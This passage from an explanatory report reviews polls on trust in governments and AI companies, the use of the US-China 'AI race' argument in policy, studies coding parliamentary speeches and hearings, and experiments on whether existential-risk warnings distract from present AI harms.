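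Support was even higher, at 80%, for letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". In that wording, somebody has already established the danger. When Verasight asked about a real model, most people had no view on who should do that.

Many people choose independent experts when pollsters offer them as an alternative to government and industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on a poll from early October in which people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international body each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody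 on the list. About half of respondents did not pick the experts, even with three choices.

Neither of the two favorites has a record that people can judge. The agency doesn't exist, and the term "independent experts" leaves open who would choose and pay them. The polls therefore show that people like the idea of independent judgment, but not how much trust a real institution would keep after its first unpopular decision.

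It is also unclear whether Americans distrust AI companies more than their government. The Verasight question suggests that they do, as does Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, in which 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports another September poll, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In February, however, Pew found that more people doubted the government (67%) than the companies (59%). But Pew asked about a different task for each, and someone can believe that companies will probably behave responsibly and also that the government would fail to stop them if they didn't.

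### Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Americans are unusually distrustful of their government on AI, though people in Japan and Hungary trust theirs about as little. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and Stanford HAI reproduced the results. In the United States, 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 32% in Japan and 33% in Hungary. The share was 39% in Great Britain, 40% in Canada, 42% in France, 49% in Germany, Belgium and Ireland, 50% in Italy and 55% in Spain. Poland had the highest share of any European Union member in the survey, at 61%.

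The highest figures were in Southeast Asia, with 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. They help raise the average to 54%. The average weights countries equally, so Singapore counts as much as India.

These figures are a poor guide to which governments regulate AI well. People in Southeast Asia are also among the world's most optimistic about AI, and people who expect little harm have less reason to worry about whether officials can prevent it. In some countries, people may hesitate to criticize the government in a survey. Singapore's government may deserve its 81%, but showing that would take evidence of how it has regulated AI.

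Trust in the EU also matters for Europeans because the EU wrote the AI Act, the main AI law that applies to them. In a 25-country survey from spring 2025, Pew found that Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of the EU's ability to regulate AI effectively, and Greeks and Italians among the least. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 44% trusted their own government.

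That 44% is much higher than the 31% that Ipsos found in the United States the same spring. Since Pew asked about regulating "effectively", people may have thought their government more capable than conscientious, or the different answer options may have affected the results. The format of the answers clearly matters. In the spring 2025 survey, 47% of Americans distrusted their government to regulate AI effectively, and in February 2026 Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to do so. The real change was probably about five points rather than 20, because Pew's confidence question had already produced 62% in 2024.

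### Why people want action from a government they distrust

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, according to Navigator Research. Two studies have looked at whether people who trust the government less are also less likely to want regulation, as they would be if distrust made people oppose government action.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". The average was 5.28, with Britain at 5.54, the United States at 5.40 and Germany at 5.30. Britons, who had little trust in their government on AI, were among the strongest supporters of regulation. The British figure is less precise than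 it looks, because few people with little education took part and some of their answers were weighted to count for as many as 16 people.

Lundgren and Tallberg then compared individuals, allowing for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. People with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. The researchers had not planned the analysis of trust in advance, and their data are consistent with a modest positive effect of up to about 0.3 points, but not with a strong one.

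In the main part of the study, each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in their aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer assigns the features at random, which makes it possible to measure how much each one affects people's choices.

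People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose a proposal if the government, rather than firms, would write the rules. Britons, Germans, Americans and the Chinese preferred the government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred that it write the rules. Trust therefore seems to affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules.

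Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They analyzed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 Americans, conducted between May and July 2023, and concluded that people who trust the government are more supportive of slowing AI down and of banning some advanced systems. But the simple correlations in their data show that people who trusted the government more tended to support these measures less. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with trust was −0.28 for a slowdown and −0.20 for bans.

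Both results can be true, because people who trust the government on AI mostly trust AI companies too, and people who trust the companies see little need for a slowdown. Take 100 imaginary people:

| | Trust AI companies | Distrust AI companies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the government | 40 people, 40% want a slowdown | 10 people, 80% want a slowdown | 50 people, 48% want a slowdown |
| Distrust the government | 10 people, 30% want a slowdown | 40 people, 70% want a slowdown | 50 people, 62% want a slowdown |

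In each of the first two columns, support for a slowdown is 10 points higher among people who trust the government. Overall it is 14 points lower among them, because four in five of them also trust the companies. A senator looking for allies needs the overall figures, since people who distrust the government are more likely to support a slowdown. A researcher who wants to separate trust in government from trust in the companies needs the comparison within each column, although even that can't prove that trust causes the support.

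The size of the effect also depended on how Bullock and colleagues measured trust. Their main measure averaged three questions, but two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from whether they deserve trust. With that measure, support for a slowdown rose by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust in government, after allowing for trust in companies and in AI itself. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) With only the question that used the word "trust", the figure fell to 0.09. The team warned against reading too much into its measure.

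The two studies agree that fear of AI matters far more to support for regulation than trust in government does. In the AIMS data, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both a slowdown and bans. People who fear AI want someone to act, and only the government can pass laws.

Some people may both distrust the government on AI and want it to do more because they think it has been too lax. A teacher in Utah, for example, complained to the Associated Press that the administration would let companies "do whatever they want". She was criticizing the government for inaction, and regulation would satisfy her. Polls that measure only trust count her together with people who want the government to leave AI alone.

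Rules can also reduce the need to trust officials. A law that makes companies publish their safety tests lets outsiders check the results, so it would be useful even if nobody believed the government. That may be why such requirements poll so well. In a June Verasight poll, 89% of adults said companies should have to disclose safety-test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

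Some of the demand for AI rules may be shallow, because people give up nothing by telling a pollster they support them. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% still said yes. Asking people to choose between issues is a harder test of that demand. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% chose AI and 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. The share choosing AI had been only 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August.

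Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, in the middle of that rise. Politicians' warnings may have made people more concerned, or politicians may have spoken up because they noticed that concern was growing. The Cato Institute's analysis of counterterrorism would predict the second. Monthly polls can't separate the two explanations, especially when AI was in the news for many other reasons.

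Support for AI rules also depends on the alternative a survey offers. In a survey that Ipsos ran with Google, which sells AI, 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 41% thought it more important to protect affected industries through regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred safety to innovation. The results are compatible, because Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between medical progress and protecting industries, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked them to choose between innovation and "people's safety". A politician could cite the Ipsos result to argue that the public wants less regulation, or Lundgren and Tallberg's to argue that it wants more.

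### Do people accept the race argument?

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Accepting that argument requires believing that China is a serious competitor in AI, that it matters a great deal who leads, and that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. Pollsters have asked about the first two beliefs separately but hardly at all about the third.

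People who invoke the AI race usually warn that the United States might fall behind China, but many Americans think it already has. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 36% of adults said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and only 12% said the reverse. Another 18% thought the two countries were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026.

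Americans are less sure that leading matters. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Both supporters and opponents of the race argument could cite these results accurately, since 77% of Americans think leadership is at least somewhat important but most don't think it is extremely or very important.

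The groups most likely to think that China is ahead are also less likely to think that leadership matters. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% to 30%) but less likely to call US leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%). Women and men differed in the same way. If fear of falling behind made people care about leading, we would expect the opposite. Attitudes to national power, or to Trump, who often talks about AI dominance, may matter more. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

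AP-NORC asked in September how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with countries like China as extremely or very important, the Associated Press reported. About eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share to protecting workers. But people could rate every goal extremely important, so the poll doesn't show which goals they would sacrifice for others.

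A fair test of the race argument would be to ask people whether they still want safety rules if China doesn't adopt them. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards comes close, since it mentioned slower development as a drawback, but it did not mention China. In the same poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who accepted a delay in general might have refused one that put China ahead. So far, the polls show that many Americans see China as a strong rival. There is little sign that most would give up safety rules to beat it, but pollsters haven't asked the question in a way that would settle the matter.

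### What the polls don't ask

None of these surveys asked people whether they believed a particular official statement about AI. The closest was Verasight's question about who should judge a model.

General distrust could make some official statements more convincing. Most voters think the Trump administration takes AI's risks too lightly. If it announced that a model was dangerous, those voters might reason that the evidence must be strong to overcome the administration's reluctance. They would also have reason to discount reassurances from the same officials, so a single survey question about trust can't capture both reactions.

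Many people may never hear the statement. More than half of Verasight's sample felt they knew too little about a dispute between the US government and a leading AI company to say which side they trusted more. A technical announcement about encryption is unlikely to reach more people than that dispute did.

Pollsters could fill much of this gap with a few extra questions. After the encryption announcement of 2 December, for example, they could have quoted the agencies' reassurance and asked people whether they had heard it and whether they believed it. They could also have asked whether the agencies knew enough to say so, and whether they would have admitted it if the threat had been worse. Those two questions would have measured trust in the agencies' competence separately from trust in their honesty. Pollsters would have to survey the same people again once the truth was known to learn how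 a false alarm or a false reassurance affects trust.

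## What politicians say about AI: studies of speeches, hearings and policy documents

Researchers have studied large or carefully chosen sets of speeches, hearings and official documents to find out how often politicians warn about AI and what they want done about it. Polls on politicians and AI measure public opinion, so they don't show what politicians have been saying. News coverage is a poor guide because alarming speeches get more attention than dull ones.

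### How researchers turn speeches into numbers

Researchers choose a set of texts, code them by sorting each passage into categories such as "threat" or "opportunity", and check whether another person would sort the passages the same way. The choice of texts can determine the result. For example, researchers who collect only military documents will find many mentions of enemies.

The largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched them for words related to AI and automation in many languages, which left 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 that concerned AI's effects on work and to record whether each speaker described a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The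 model was given no information about the speaker's party beyond what the speech revealed.

To check the model, a person coded 538 speeches and agreed with it 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. However, some of this agreement can be due to chance. If two people each label 90 of 100 speeches "not about work", choosing them at random, they will agree on about 82 speeches. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the two people agreed on 91 speeches, kappa would be 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100.

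Agreement (kappa) was 0.95 for the 538 speeches. It fell to 0.68 when a second person coded 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult, so the model was less reliable on borderline cases. The model also classified only the speeches that the word search found, so the results leave out any it missed.

### What members of parliament say about AI and work

AI is still a small subject in parliaments. Speeches that used AI-related words made up 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026. The share of those speeches that also dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches about both AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

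When members of parliament described AI as a threat to work, they talked mostly about lost jobs and income, which made up 53.1% of the threat content. Another 19.5% was about control over workers, 14.8% about falling behind in the AI economy and 12.5% about gaps in skills. These figures are less solid than the rest of the study because Chueri and Törnberg used software to group similar summaries and then named the groups themselves. They treat the groups as an aid to interpretation rather than as tested categories.

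The study covered only speeches about AI and work, so the 53.1% figure also isn't evidence that politicians worry more about jobs than about cyberattacks or extinction.

Even on this subject, speakers proposed promoting AI more often than restraining it. Investment in AI and help with adopting it made up 55.2% of the responses they proposed, regulation 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Among liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, about a third did, while 80% to 86% described it as an opportunity. Sanders's warning about nearly 100 million jobs is therefore typical of the left but not of parliaments as a whole. Speeches in the US Congress leaned strongly toward describing AI as an opportunity.

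Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. We would expect this if officials play down dangers that voters might blame them for. But governments also have investments and AI strategies to announce, which would give the same result. A better test would follow the same parties as they enter and leave office.

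None of these counts measures threat inflation, because a careful estimate of job losses and a wild one both count as "threat". Measuring inflation would require comparing each claim with the evidence behind it.

### How claims travel through a hearing

Hearing transcripts may show ideas passing between witnesses and lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three beliefs that witnesses from technology companies expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the nation's values by building it.

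Her best example shows how a claim can lose its caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Neither man needed to lie for a hope to be restated as a use, and warnings could lose their caveats in the same way.

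The transcripts are weaker evidence that senators got their ideas from the industry. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also worried at the first hearing that China was building its Communist Party's values into AI, and the technology executive whom Leach quotes warning against China's approach to regulation did not speak until the fifth. Senators and executives may have got these ideas from the same news coverage.

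Leach also infers that Blumenthal thought a pause in AI development was unworkable. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", which could equally be a prediction about Congress.

She is openly critical of the industry. She coded the hearings alone and chose examples rather than counting how often each belief appeared. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but also says that 21 people testified, which would make industry a little under half. The Anthropic model's attack on lattice cryptography has since undermined her premise that AI models only copy existing knowledge.

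### Threat language and risk language

Politicians can call AI a security problem using either threat language or risk language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguished the two in 25 US texts from government bodies, expert groups and the media. In threat language, the speaker names an enemy ("burglars are coming tonight") and demands urgent, exceptional action. A speaker using risk language instead describes conditions that could lead to harm ("the lock on the back door is weak") and asks for prevention, usually through ordinary rules.

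Researchers found passages about both military matters and regulation in official documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned military matters and 3.34% concerned regulation. The report mentioned China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.60% of the coded passages concerned military matters and 20.32% concerned regulation.

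Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this is mainly because security bodies look for enemies, while civilian departments manage risks. They also noticed that most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term, but they had too few texts to say whether the president was the reason. The commission's report and Biden's order differ in purpose, date and president, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these factors.

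How politicians describe the threat matters because different descriptions suggest different remedies. A government that fears a rival will want speed and secrecy, while one that fears that AI will help criminals make biological weapons may require safeguards, which also protect other countries. These remedies can overlap. If the United States makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal.

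Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should prefer risk language and deal with AI through ordinary politics where they can. They work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which works on risk management and paid for the study. They don't report testing whether a second coder would have agreed with their coding. Risk language is also not always more accurate, since an official can calmly exaggerate a probability and some threats are real.

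### Stories that leave governments one choice

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three manifestos to see how their stories about the future can rule out policies before anyone has debated them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments leave technology alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to deepen inequality unless the communities it harms gain power over it.

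According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, all three stories treat the future as fixed unless people adopt one remedy. A minister who accepts one of these stories may stop looking for others. Someone convinced that all regulation stops growth, for instance, won't ask which rules would do it little harm.

However, "fixed unless" differs from fatalism because it leaves one good choice. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics also leaves only one, and may be right. This kind of story is a problem only if there are other good options, such as another treatment in the doctor's case.

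No government wrote any of the three manifestos, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. But they see similar assumptions in official policy. Biden's order, for example, set reporting rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They read this as a belief that bigger models are always more dangerous. A simpler explanation is that regulators can measure computing power before a model exists but can't yet measure what the model will do.

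### The race argument since 2017

American politicians have used the story of a race with China more flexibly than any other. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the story's history through advertisements, testimony and lobbying papers. One of the co-authors summarized it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

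American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using these fears. That year Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match skilled people at most mental tasks.) One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

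Under Biden, the race argument supported restrictions on China. In October 2022 his administration sharply limited China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. After ChatGPT was released the next month, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would permanently dominate the others. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, so withholding them looked like a way to keep China from building AGI first.

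Under Trump, officials used the same argument to support removing restrictions at home. On the day he revoked Biden's main AI order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model called R1. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". The administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance".

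Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, so they defined winning differently. For Sacks, the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, and by that definition selling chips to China can count as a win.

| When | Who made the argument | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
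| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
| 2024 | A campaign with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More data centers and looser copyright rules |
| Trump's second term | Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip exports |

The same argument can support such different policies because it concerns only the gap between two countries. A government can widen that gap by slowing its rival or by speeding itself up, and the argument doesn't establish which would work or what the drawbacks would be. Someone can therefore agree that China is a serious rival and still reject every policy in the table.

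People can also use the argument to change the subject in the way Kaufmann described. California's bill was about whether companies should test powerful models before releasing them. Its opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", which invited people to base their decision on concerns about China instead.

Invoking China does not always get a measure through Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race, but the ban never became law. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, exaggerated in telling Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

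### Is China racing?

Talk of an AI "race" often combines three claims: that China competes with the United States in AI, that China is rushing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that the winner would gain lasting dominance. Evidence for the first claim is strong, but it doesn't establish the other two.

Chinese policy documents give little support to the second claim. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry, strengthening the economy and coping with an aging population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would probably require.

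*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race that the US must win at any cost.

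The best argument that the competition is real starts with China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese models improved quickly despite US export controls, and US agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. A country could also gain a great military or economic advantage without building AGI, by using ordinary AI better than its rivals.

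The evidence of Chinese restraint may also have another explanation. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese companies may spend less because they have other priorities or because they can't get the chips. If export controls are the reason, the low spending shows that the controls work, not that China doesn't want to race. Published plans also wouldn't reveal a secret program, but treating the lack of evidence as proof of one would be the circular reasoning that Kaufmann warned about.

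Some people who fear superintelligence also want the United States to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to make its systems safe, while one in a close contest could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack to prevent the United States from winning, and that the US government would use its lead to make AI safe. They see little sign that the Trump administration is interested in doing so. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that buys shares in energy, chip and data center companies, so he profits from the build-out he recommended.

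Talk of an AI race may also help create one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. Chinese officials who read that would have reason to start a similar program. Sacks of New America recalled a participant at a conference in Shanghai saying that the opening line of Trump's plan had made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. That is one person's account, but it describes a harm that people who make the race argument usually don't mention.

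The critics of the race argument have commitments too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and its editor is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. Transformer's article nevertheless reports that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy on China.

### Would deregulation win the race?

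*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the argument, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that the United States should drop its safety rules because China is racing to develop AI. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if China is racing. Vice President Vance made the argument at the 2025 Paris summit, when he warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI made a similar case to the White House, citing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

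Abiri says the argument works only if the lead a country gains by deregulating lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost safeguards take away. He thinks none of these is true.

Abiri's main point is that countries copy each other, so he expects that scrapping AI rules to get ahead will give none of them an advantage and will leave them all less safe. Similarly, if two rival shipping lines both cancelled safety inspections to sail a day sooner, neither would gain on the other and both would lose more ships.

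As evidence that leads don't last, he cites figures from early 2025 showing that the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that disappears that fast is a weak reason to give up safeguards. But Sacks used DeepSeek's progress to argue the opposite, that a close race leaves no time to spare. The figures can't settle this, because a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months separate the two countries or how much harm a rival could do in that time.

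Abiri's evidence on innovation is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which generally had only small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged cleaner inventions. AI rules may have similar effects, but delaying a model for months of testing is quite different from limiting exhaust fumes.

Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri's own remedy. If dangerous abilities spread between countries within months, strict rules in one country protect its people only until a less careful country catches up. This is a reason to seek international agreements, which talk of an AI race makes harder to reach. National rules would still reduce dangers that arise at home, such as a company releasing a model that helps users make weapons.

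Abiri teaches at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen and has affiliations at Yale and in Singapore. His argument applies equally to China's rules, though an American opponent might still hold his post in China against him.

### Belief and influence

Transcripts don't show whether a speaker is sincere, but the speaker's interests offer a clue. Nvidia sells chips and says the United States will win the AI race by exporting them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls. We would expect this if companies choose whichever version of the race argument suits their business, but their staff may also be sincere, because people tend to join companies whose outlook they share. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the race story probably believe it and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Researchers would need private messages or meeting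 minutes to tell them apart.

Showing that words changed a decision is just as hard. The 2022 chip controls are one of the better cases, because reporters at *Wired* looked at the people involved as well as the arguments. They traced the controls to a few officials who had worked together at a Washington think tank and in the White House science office. One of them had also worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended tighter controls the year before. The idea could have reached the government through these officials, but Biden might have made the same decision without the talk of a race, since limiting a rival's military technology is an old policy.

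Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts in the same period. The Pentagon may have listened to them, or it may have wanted the products anyway.

### A forecast in a budget speech

The public seldom learns what evidence a politician had for a claim about AI. One exception began on 20 May 2025 with the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that the EU should commit less of its money years in advance, and she used AI as her example. In the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected this "already next year".

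The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for its evidence. About three months later, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. These were three heads of AI or chip companies (Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia) and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The council later complained to the EU's ombudsman that the Commission had used ChatGPT to help write this reply, citing a ChatGPT link as evidence.

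On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and their number later passed 200. Their letter, reproduced in peberanek's blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' forecasts "marketing statements". A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts predicted, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

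The scientists were right that three of the four sources had a commercial interest in AI. But in describing the Commission's evidence, their letter named the three executives and omitted Bengio, who was not promoting the most powerful models and had called in 2023 for a pause in training them. The Commission's reply was also evasive. Its spokesperson denied a stronger claim than von der Leyen's, which was that AI would "approach human reasoning".

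Her comparison with 2050 may also have made progress look faster than it was. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That is a much harder target than approaching human reasoning, so if her 2050 date came from forecasts of that kind, she was comparing dates for two different levels of ability.

Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning looks fairly accurate, though the evidence for it was weak. There is no agreed definition of "approaching" human reasoning, but a model that can find new attacks on advanced cryptography can reasonably be said to do so.

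Two of her critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation has already shaped EU policy. They cite the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission published that plan on 9 April 2025, almost six weeks before the speech, so the speech can't have caused it. More likely, both came from beliefs that officials already held. Von der Leyen also didn't need the forecast to argue for a flexible budget, since her argument was that nobody can predict what the EU will face.

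## Experiments on how people respond to AI warnings

Framing experiments can show whether the way politicians describe AI's dangers changes what people think, by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. This avoids a problem with polls, in which people who remember hearing warnings may have been worried already. However, several studies of AI warnings did not compare randomly assigned groups, and most measured people's reactions on the same day.

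### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

Many critics say that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some of these critics want opposite policies. The editors thought that doomsday talk weakened calls for regulation, whereas Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley feared that it would lead to too much regulation.

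In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

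Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
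| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance, so they adjusted their results for this. Only three differences in the table remained significant: the two increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, and the first experiment's increase for immediate harm. The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and may also have increased worry about present harms, if they affected it at all.

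The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the best evidence of distraction, and it only just missed the threshold after the adjustment. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, where a rough margin of error, calculated from the published figures, makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the two experiments differed. In the second, half of the people were British, and each person rated one statement about immediate harm rather than all of them.

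Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because people can give every danger a high score. Someone might rate extinction and biased software equally serious but have time to write to a politician about only one of them. Reading five headlines in one sitting can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. That fits the evidence better than the flat denial in the study's title.

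### Do they distract legislators?

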